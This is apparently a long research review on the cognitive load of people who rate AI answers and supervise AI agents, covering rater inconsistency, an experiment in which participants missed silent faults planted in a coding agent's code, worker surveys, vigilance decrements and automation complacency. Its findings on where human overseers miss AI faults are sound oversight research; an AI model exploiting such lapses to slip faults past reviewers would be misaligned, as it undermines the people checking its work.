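Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reportedly flipped the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. If so, the choice of raters strongly affects what a model learns to refuse.

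These figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters, who were stricter, and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. The flips come from a simulation with panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the 18.6% counts both sets of flips, filtering out the less consistent raters flips about 11% of verdicts.

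Good judgment can also make a rater look inconsistent on this ratio. Suppose one rater scores every request about self-harm at 90. Another gives 10 to a question about spotting warning signs in a friend and 95 to a request for methods. The first rater counts as consistent and the second as inconsistent, although only the second distinguishes between the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure load, so none of this is evidence of it. Judging a greeting takes almost no mental capacity, so overload probably doesn't explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. Boredom, indifference or a misunderstanding of the scale would explain them better. Inattention is probably not the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. To link inconsistency to load, researchers would have to vary how demanding the work is and see whether the same raters contradict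 themselves more often when it is more demanding.

### Is a slow rater under more load?

Time per item is easy to record, and in the emotion-labelling study it rose together with mental demand. In two other studies, it would have been a misleading measure of mental demand. Yang and colleagues' raters took about the same median time to rank descriptions as to correct them, but found ranking much more demanding. The mean time was a third longer for ranking, because a few difficult prompts took a very long time. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, participants took longer with the tool that some of them said had saved mental work.

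Time can also fall for reasons unrelated to how demanding an item is. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people took an average of 146 seconds to label a video when an AI system suggested labels and 190 seconds when it did not. Raters can save time by checking a good suggestion or by accepting it without looking.

Practice has a similar effect. The students in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and under 9 seconds in the sixth batch. Most of this speed-up came early, while they still agreed well with each other. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off. They took almost exactly as long to label the tweets they agreed on as the ones they disagreed on.

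Recorded times also include any interruptions while a rater has an item open. Niu and colleagues dropped every comment that took more than 60 seconds, and CH-Wang and colleagues dropped times far from the median. These rules are reasonable, but they may discard the items that raters found hardest.

### Does disagreement mean overload?

How much raters agree depends heavily on how the task is set up. In the emotion study, raters' choices overlapped more with 11 labels than with 30, partly because two people who would have chosen different words had to use the same one. Researchers often treat agreement as a sign of quality, so an employer might take falling agreement as a sign of overload when a change in the task could also explain it.

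Ready-made answers raise agreement too. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people wrote out the unstated assumptions in political arguments. Most found more than two hours a day "excruciating" because of the mental load, and said their work got worse after that. Two of them later checked some of the others' work, and could write their own version or select an existing one. They agreed with the original raters more often than the original raters agreed with one another. Selecting an answer is presumably less work than writing one, but the higher agreement doesn't prove this, because people who choose from the same short list will agree more often anyway.

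Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The researchers think that people who work at the same time are in a similar state and apply similar standards. However, the batches labelled close together were also the early ones, so other changes during the project could have contributed. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been talking in the same room, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

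Raters can also disagree because they are taking the task seriously. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters prompted to draw on their own lived experience with 44 who were not. The prompted raters' labels for the same item were more spread out, at 2.05 bits against 1.88 (labels divided evenly among four options would have a spread of 2 bits). The prompted raters spent 198 seconds per item and the others 210, which is not a significant difference, so there is no sign that the prompted raters rushed.

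CH-Wang and colleagues' raters had a kappa of 0.47 for which answer was better and almost no agreement on which passages to mark. Nobody had asked them to mark every good or bad passage, so two raters could mark different faults and each still agree that the other's were faults. Shared shortcuts, by contrast, raise agreement, so a team of exhausted raters who all pick the longer answer will agree perfectly.

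### What public datasets leave out

In principle, researchers could look for signs of load in the millions of preference labels that raters have already given. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why this is difficult. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The datasets usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. Many also include the time of each label, but they don't reliably identify the rater. They usually lack any record of what she had seen before, how long she had been working, how heavy her workload was and when she took breaks. Each gap rules out a different check:

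- Without the rater's identity, nobody can compare her with herself, which matters because people differ so much in how they use a scale.
- Without the order of items, nobody can tell whether a careless choice came fifth or fifty-fifth, or look for straight-lining.
- Without breaks and time on task, a gap of 20 minutes between two labels could be a difficult item or lunch.

Repeated items are also rare in the more widely used datasets, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same people had rated identical or similar items. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the time of every label along with their tweets, and nearly all of their analysis of the students' work depends on those times.

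## What has been measured in people who supervise AI agents?

Researchers have measured the load of supervising AI agents even less often than the load of rating answers. Most of the relevant studies come from programming, where agents are common and a test can show whether the code works. The most detailed experiment recorded how well people caught an agent's faults, but its paper reports no workload scores. Other researchers looked for signs of load in students who used a chatbot to write or understand code, and workers in a large survey reported how tiring they find AI.

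### Silent and visible faults

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. When a participant asked for a feature, the agent put its code straight into the file. The participant could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automated checks before the participant could move on, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

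Each participant got two tasks of each kind:

- The agent's first attempt was correct.
- It had a silent fault, which the checks did not detect.
- It failed visibly, because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds. The silent fault was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

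Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a usable result. This figure depends heavily on the choice of faults. Nine of 12 people resolved the one about refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The share resolved also rose with programming skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

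The 39% is a hit rate, and the paper gives no matching false-alarm rate, which would show how often participants "corrected" code that was already right. Without it, readers can't calculate the participants' sensitivity or criterion, which makes one of the more encouraging results harder to interpret. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three, and the share of silent faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants aimed their checks better in the second round and interpreted the results better. But one participant mentioned suspecting a trap after the first round, so some of the improvement could come from a greater readiness to find fault with anything.

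### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how confident people are in the solution and how thoroughly they think they checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. *Behavioural* oversight is what they do to check it, such as reading the code, running tests or going back to the requirements. *Effective* oversight is whether they resolve the planted fault.

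Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting missed faults. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed a silent fault. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a success. Seeing their results did not make participants' confidence significantly more accurate in the second round.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one of their silent faults and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the fault they resolved. Participants also gave themselves higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer or ran the code more often than usual. However, people who generally gave high ratings did not generally spend longer or run more tests than people who gave low ones.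 An employer could therefore use a drop in one reviewer's ratings as a prompt to look at her work, but could not use the ratings to find the most careful reviewer. Even the first use is uncertain, because participants gave the ratings after each task, and someone who has just found a fault has good reason to think she was thorough.

Activity was a poor guide too. The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks:

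| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more faults without following this route. The largest drop-off came early, when participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence of the fault that was on the screen. Counting tests and messages would have suggested that participants were overseeing the agent in more than 90% of tasks.

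None of these results measure the participants' cognitive load. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper does not report their scores. They also wore a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals, but these did not reliably differ between the three kinds of task or between resolved and missed faults. The signals mostly showed participants becoming calmer over the session.

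Their eye movements were no more helpful. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved a fault (147) than when they missed one (167). But the 16 people who did both made about seven more fixations per minute when they resolved a fault. The overall difference probably arose because people who were good at finding faults generally made fewer fixations. A program trained on it could therefore identify good reviewers without detecting when any of them was reviewing well.

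### Why did successful reviews take longer?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They spent 62% of that time not typing when they resolved the fault, compared with 43% when they missed it. The obvious explanation is that people who read carefully take longer and find more faults.

But finding a fault also adds the time needed to fix it. Suppose two programmers each examine the refund code for five minutes. One notices nothing and hands it in. The other notices the error, explains it to the agent, waits for a new version and tests it, which takes another five minutes. Their total times are 5 and 10 minutes, although both spent equally long looking for faults. Time without typing has the same weakness, because it can include waiting for the agent as well as reading.

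Comparing the tasks gives another reason for doubt. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where only one of 12 resolved the silent fault, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where nine did. A long review may mean that someone is being careful, repairing a fault, or lost. To measure the benefit of longer scrutiny, researchers would have to compare the time some participants took to recognise the fault with the time others spent searching before they gave up.

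### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI before the experiment. One said the shock of discovering that an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, one correct task is enough to make people relax again.

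The evidence is thin, since the 11 tasks came from only six people. The two groups also had partly different tasks, though the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The paper reports an overall success rate of 40% for silent faults that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 out of 35, but its two counts add up to 13.

Visible failures made no overall difference to how often participants resolved silent faults. Participants resolved 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. However, half of the tasks in the "before" group were in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first, so this comparison would probably miss a lasting effect. Any effect is more likely to be on how much effort people choose to spend than on how much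 the task demands. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious.

### The "brain fry" survey

A survey of 1,488 US workers by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, attracted wide attention in March 2026. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) described the survey in *Harvard Business Review*. According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

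Rogelberg's example of "high oversight" is reading and interpreting text from a chatbot, and her example of lower oversight is an agent that completes administrative tasks. "High oversight" was therefore not specific to supervising agents, and the result reflects the load of reviewing finished work more than the load of approving an agent's actions.

The percentages are also less precise than they sound. As with the NASA-TLX, a 14% higher rating does not mean 14% more effort. On a scale from 1 to 5, it could be the difference between 3.0 and 3.4.

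The term "brain fry" comes from a separate question. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity." Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. The rate was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. At most about 208 people in the whole sample could have answered yes, so comparisons between occupations may rest on very few people.

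A survey like this can show that many people recognise an experience, and can help researchers choose which jobs to study more closely. It can also measure attitudes that matter to employers. Of the workers who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

A single survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. A demanding job may involve more AI output to check and also tire people for other reasons. Someone already exhausted may find the same amount of checking more burdensome and rate everything higher. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same workers as their oversight duties changed, or assign the duties at random.

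The "brain fry" question makes this problem worse because it asks respondents to judge whether AI caused their fatigue. A single episode, even years earlier, would be enough for them to answer yes. Without a matching question about fatigue from meetings or email, we can't tell whether 14% is high. The evidence that tired workers made more mistakes is also self-reported, so it does not show that they missed more of the AI's errors.

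BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on how to adopt AI. Bedard recommends redesigning jobs and training staff, which are services that consultancies sell. A repeat by researchers without such an interest would be useful, though BCG's interest is no reason to think the answers are wrong.

According to Axios, the survey also found that using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks can reduce brain fry. Whether AI tires people may depend on which part of their job it takes over.

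### Does load fall, or move from writing to checking?

Programmers often describe a shift from writing code to checking it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers questioned at two points in time said that routine coding took less effort and that they increasingly supervised code written by AI. Checking became a larger share of their work, but the amount of code they reviewed did not clearly increase. That share can grow simply because writing takes less time.

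In an experiment reported in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), participants wrote code by hand in 99% of recorded instances of implementation when they worked alone, and in 48% when they had a language model. With the model, they also reached the checking stage sooner and had more time for it. Of the 16 participants who left the writing to the AI, 11 spent the checking stage examining its code by hand.

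These studies describe how people divide their work, not their cognitive load. Three experiments with students came closer to measuring load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studied students reading code. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) had students write programs from diagrams. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) had them complete three functions in C.

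| | Reading code | Writing from diagrams | Completing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| Comparison | The same people with and without Gemini | The same people with and without ChatGPT | One group with ChatGPT, another with web search |
| Signs of higher load with AI | Responses to a buzzer 11.2% slower | None | None |
| Signs of lower load with AI | None | A change in EEG in the first task, more blinks in the second | Ratings of effort rose less from task to task |
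| No significant difference | NASA-TLX | Heart, skin, fixations | Ratings of difficulty, pupils, heart |

White and colleagues used the detection response task, in which students responded to vibrations from a small motor on the shoulder or arm. The students read a piece of code with or without a chatbot, then answered four questions about it without AI. They responded to the vibrations 12.7% more slowly when they read with the chatbot. After reading with it, they were still 6.9% slower while answering the questions. Yet their scores were almost the same whether they had read with the chatbot (3.22 out of 4) or without it (3.23).

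The researchers suggest that the chatbot adds a second task, because students have to write prompts, read its explanations and compare them with the code. They suggest that the students then understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer the questions. Typing does not explain the difference, since the researchers excluded responses made while students typed. About a quarter of the students said they had read the chatbot's explanation instead of the code.

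The paper's title somewhat overstates its results, because the load students reported with AI was not significantly lower or higher. The questionnaire was also much less likely to detect a difference than the vibration responses were, because the researchers had 8,048 of those responses and only about 120 completed questionnaires. Students also filled in the questionnaire after the questions, by which time the difference in their response times had shrunk by nearly half. The study is still a good example of how load might change without a questionnaire detecting it.

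Burelli and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. The ratio of theta to alpha waves in the EEG, which tends to rise with load, was lower with ChatGPT in the first of two 20-minute tasks but not in the second. Students blinked more often with ChatGPT only in the second task, which can also mean lower load in work that requires close looking. The effects were small, and the use of AI and the order of the tasks together explained only about 2% of the variation in the EEG ratio.

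Burelli and colleagues interpret these signals as lower engagement, because the model did part of the work. Lower engagement could be a welcome relief or a sign that students did not check the solution properly, and the signals cannot be used to tell which. They also found that skin conductance early in the task was related to how well students did without AI, but not with it. A sensor reading that is related to performance when people write their own code may therefore not be when they supervise an AI.

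In Bergh and colleagues' experiment, both groups began with the same average rating of mental effort, 2.9 out of 9. Effort then rose more in the group without ChatGPT than in the group with it, by an extra 1.3 points on the second task and 1.1 points on the third. Students in both groups rated the later tasks as harder, but their pupils were narrower during them, which is another case of measures moving in opposite directions. The heart results are inconclusive because only about a third of the recordings were usable.

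The students with ChatGPT also finished sooner, in 16 minutes on average instead of 24, and got better marks for their code, 89% against 69%. But when the researchers asked them straight afterwards to recall a line of the code they had submitted, 24% could not recall even part of one, compared with 4% of the other group. Some may have read the code carefully without memorising it, but an overseer who can't remember what she approved will still find it harder to explain or defend.

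One way to reconcile the three experiments is that load fell where the AI took over writing and rose where it gave people more to read and compare. The two can happen in the same job. Suppose a programmer normally spends 30 minutes writing a feature, with a load of 50 on some scale, and 10 minutes checking it, with a load of 70. With an agent, he spends 5 minutes on instructions and 20 minutes checking. If *t* is the time spent on each part and *L* its load, then

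$$\text{average load} = \frac{\sum t_i L_i}{\sum t_i}, \qquad \text{accumulated load} = \sum t_i L_i$$

His average load rises from 55 to 66 because he spends most of his time on the more demanding part. His accumulated load for the feature falls by a quarter, from 2,200 to 1,650, because he finishes 15 minutes earlier. But if he uses those 15 minutes to start another feature, spending 5 on instructions and 10 on checking, his accumulated load over the original 40 minutes is 2,600, 18% more than before. The numbers are invented, and real workload scores do not strictly allow this arithmetic, but the example shows how AI could make the day more tiring even though each feature takes less work.

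A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they felt they had to do more because AI made more possible, and that they read AI's results line by line because they were accountable for them.

Higher load is not always a bad sign. Burelli and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which programmers checked AI-written code. Those who knew an AI had written it performed better but had a higher workload, perhaps because they examined the code more closely.

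All three student experiments used chatbots that answered when asked, not agents that worked through a task by themselves. None included programmers who click "allow" every few minutes between other tasks. A log can easily record how often these programmers approve requests, but not how much attention they had left at the time.

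## Does higher load make judgments less accurate?

Higher load can make judgments less accurate, but accuracy does not fall steadily as load rises. People often stay accurate at first by working harder, then start to take shortcuts. They also miss things when they have too little to do. Most of the evidence comes from people who watched simple displays or read medical images, so only some of it applies to people who read long AI answers.

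### How people protect their performance

In the psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control account (1997), people compare how well they are doing with how well they want to do. If they fall short, they can put in more effort or lower their goal. Extra effort protects performance on the main task, but people feel strained, neglect less important tasks, switch to simpler methods and are more tired afterwards.

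Suppose the medical rater's employer cuts her time for each pair of answers from four minutes to two. At three minutes, she gives up her short rests and still picks the better answer 90% of the time. At two and a half, she stops writing notes for her colleagues, and her accuracy is still 90%. At two, she no longer works through the dosages, and her accuracy drops to 75%. Her work gets harder at every step, but her accuracy falls only at the last one.

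An employer who tracks only accuracy will therefore notice the problem late. The missing notes would have been an earlier sign. The students in White and colleagues' experiment may be a real example. After using a chatbot, they answered questions about the code just as well but responded to the buzzer more slowly.

Hockey's account is hard to disprove with accuracy alone, because extra effort would explain steady accuracy and a lowered goal would explain a drop. A fair test also has to measure effort or performance on the neglected tasks.

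### Does performance follow an inverted U?

Many writers on workload assume that people do best under a moderate load and worse on either side of it, so a graph of performance against load looks like an upside-down U. The idea goes back to Yerkes and Dodson (1908), who gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with moderate shocks. When the difference was obvious, they learned faster as the shocks got stronger. Later writers extended this result to arousal, stress and eventually mental load, which is very different from the strength of a shock.

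The drivers of partly automated cars responded more slowly as a session went on, which is better evidence that too little work does harm. But an inverted U is easy to fit to almost any result, because researchers can say that people who improved as load rose started out underloaded and that people who got worse were overloaded. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to give the same people at least three levels of demand and predict beforehand where performance will peak.

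If the curve is real, it may partly explain why workload scores predict performance so poorly. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. If half the people in a sample have too little to do and half have too much, extra load can help the first half and hurt the second, and the two effects can cancel out.

It's also unclear which jobs count as low-load. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed research on watching for rare signals, which psychologists had long considered undemanding. People rated the workload as high, and higher still when the task required more processing. They also became more distressed and less engaged. The person who watches the fleet of vehicles may therefore find the job exhausting despite having little to do.

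### Why do people miss more as a watch goes on?

During the Second World War, radar operators spotted fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

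One explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Warm and colleagues support this view with evidence that people rate the workload as high and that blood flow to the brain changes as performance falls. Grier (2003) also favours a loss of resources over a loss of arousal.

The rival explanation is boredom, in which people withdraw their attention because the work is not stimulating enough (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008). In a related theory, people have as much capacity as before but use more of it on their own thoughts.

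High workload ratings are compatible with both the boredom account and the resource account, because people may have to work hard to stay focused on something boring. The NASA-TLX also includes frustration, which boredom could easily raise. Mackworth's telephone call seems to support the boredom account, since answering the phone is not much of a rest. But a defender of the resource account could reply that even a short change of task rests the tired part of the mind.

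A third possibility is that people still see the signals as clearly but become more reluctant to report them. This stricter criterion makes sense for someone who has learned that signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe how opinion has gone back and forth. A review in the 1970s found that the criterion nearly always became stricter and that sensitivity seldom fell. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found a fairly large average fall in sensitivity, 0.71 in units of the variation in people's scores.

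Part of that fall may be an artefact. Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, identify this as a reason researchers often cannot calculate sensitivity and criterion reliably. If a watcher raises no false alarms in either half of a session, her false-alarm rate cannot fall, so any drop in hits lowers d′ even if she has only become more cautious.

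Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. Suppose a watcher's mind is elsewhere for a proportion λ of the time, and that she then flags items at random with probability *g*. Her observed hit rate is

$$H_{\text{observed}} = (1-\lambda)H + \lambda g$$

and the same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose the mind of the reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 wanders for a fifth of the time, and she flags nothing while it does. Her hit rate falls from 80% to 64% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 8%. Her d′ is now 1.76, and her criterion has risen from 0.22 to 0.52. She appears to have become both less perceptive and more cautious, but her judgment is unchanged whenever she is paying attention.

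Researchers can separate these causes by varying how obvious the signals are. A watcher who has become stricter will miss the doubtful signals but still report the obvious ones, whereas one whose attention has lapsed will miss both. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) used this method in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* and found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and very weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, also points to lapses and changes in criterion. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* points to the same two causes and adds that people change how they guess during a lapse.

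These models show what changes during a watch, but not why people's minds wander. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still consider the cause an open question. Even without knowing the cause, an employer can still use breaks and feedback, which helped in Mackworth's studies.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

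Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a common explanation, the multiple-decision model. In this model, when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target does not change.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected a simpler cause, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times may press the key out of habit and notice the mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect nearly disappeared. Other researchers then found that people still missed many rare targets in more complicated images, so habit is probably not the whole explanation. But habit could matter for the programmer if he clicks "allow" and cannot take it back.

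Some of the effect is also reasonable, because the best criterion for flagging an item becomes stricter as faults get rarer. If missing a bad item is as harmful as flagging a good one, the same reviewer using her best criterion would miss 14% of bad items when half of all items are bad, and 87% when one in 100 is.

The low-prevalence effect means that overseers catch a smaller share of faults when an AI system is more reliable, but the system can still be safer because there are fewer faults to catch. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would let 16 faults through if 100 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, and 3 if only 10 were.

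### When other tasks compete for attention

People who monitor a reliable automated system tend to check it less as its failures become rarer. This pattern is called automation complacency, and Mao (2026) summarises earlier research on it in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

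In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. When they had nothing to do except watch the engines, they caught nearly all of them. Both the load of the other tasks and how much people had come to trust the system mattered. A similar change in trust may explain why the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent faults straight after a visible failure.

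The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent. If the engines almost never fail and the steering needs constant attention, the best strategy may be to check the engines only occasionally, and some failures will occur between checks. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less often than they should have.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong suggestion, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers did not vary the workload, so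 the study does not show whether load makes the bias worse.

Time pressure has mixed effects. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who looked for simulated threats. A vigilance decrement developed when images came at a high rate, but there was little sign of one at a low or medium rate. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve logic puzzles with help from an AI. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were useful, and people who tended to rely too much on the AI used the help differently from others. Reviewers under time pressure may therefore do badly with a review screen that works well at other times.

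Supervising more AI systems also creates time pressure. Suppose each of a programmer's agents works alone for *T* minutes and then needs a review. If he is to review *N* agents in turn and keep none of them waiting, the longest average time he can give each review is

$$r = \frac{T}{N-1}$$

If agents work for 10 minutes at a time, a reviewer who does nothing else can spend two minutes on each review with six agents, but only 75 seconds with nine. How many more faults he would miss depends on what he leaves out to save those 45 seconds. If he only cuts time he spent appreciating well-written code, he may miss no more than before.

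### The mammography trial

Breast screening resembles the review of AI outputs. Expert readers work through a long queue of images, fewer than 1% of the women have cancer, and readers seldom find out quickly about a mistake. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and both usually go through the batch in the same order. If readers miss more cancers as a batch goes on, both will be least accurate on the same women's mammograms.

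Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers would find more cancers if they worked through a batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that a fresh reader would see each woman's images. Half of the batches, chosen at random, were read this way, and the rest were read in the same order by both readers. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order, not a significant difference.

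The remedy failed because an individual reader was already about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. Readers did recall fewer women for further tests as they went on, with the rate falling from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th.

The 2024 analysis of the same trial followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate, adjusted for the women's age and screening history, fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of cancers that readers detected did not fall significantly, and the researchers concluded that accuracy improved with time on task.

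The readers' overall accuracy improved because they adopted a stricter criterion for recalling women. So few women had cancer that recalling fewer healthy women was enough to raise overall accuracy. The readers' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, measured by d′, stayed about the same.

Detection may also fall slightly. In the analysis, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that is a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. Over 100 cases, the estimated fall is about 4%. A study of 610,104 women in Norway found a fall of 5%, so the two results may hardly differ, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat the Norwegian study as partly contradicting theirs.

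Readers could also choose when to stop. Someone who feels tired after 60 cases may take a break, so the cases in position 150 come mostly from days when readers felt well. The researchers checked that recall rate and speed did not change simply because different people worked the longer sessions, but this check does not rule out differences between one person's good and bad days.

Few other studies have tested for a vigilance decrement in real work. The 2024 paper lists only four, and the table compares them with the English data.

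| Work | People | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 1944 | Not reported | Fewer detections after 30 minutes (submarines) or 45 minutes (aircraft) |
| Radar, simulated targets added to live traffic | 16 operators | No decrement |
| Baggage screening, 20 minutes or up to 60 | Two groups of screeners | No difference in simulated threats caught |
| Mammograms, Norway | 148 radiologists | Over 100 cases, 5% fewer cancers found and 19% fewer false recalls |
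| Mammograms, England | 360 readers | Over 200 cases, no significant change in cancers found, and fewer recalls |

Hancock argues that laboratory conditions create the vigilance decrement. The field studies do not prove that, but they are a good reason not to impose a break every half hour on experts who set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening experts choose the length of their sessions.

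### Do many decisions wear people out?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and worsens their later decisions. Its most famous evidence comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

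Critics doubted that the order of cases was random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Glöckner (2016) showed that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short ones then, which are mostly refusals. Similarly, a rater with five minutes left before her break might pick a quick item, and her last judgments would then look hasty even if she made each one carefully.

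Other studies have found similar patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. Forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, but analysts are probably busiest when there is a lot of news, which may also make earnings harder to predict.

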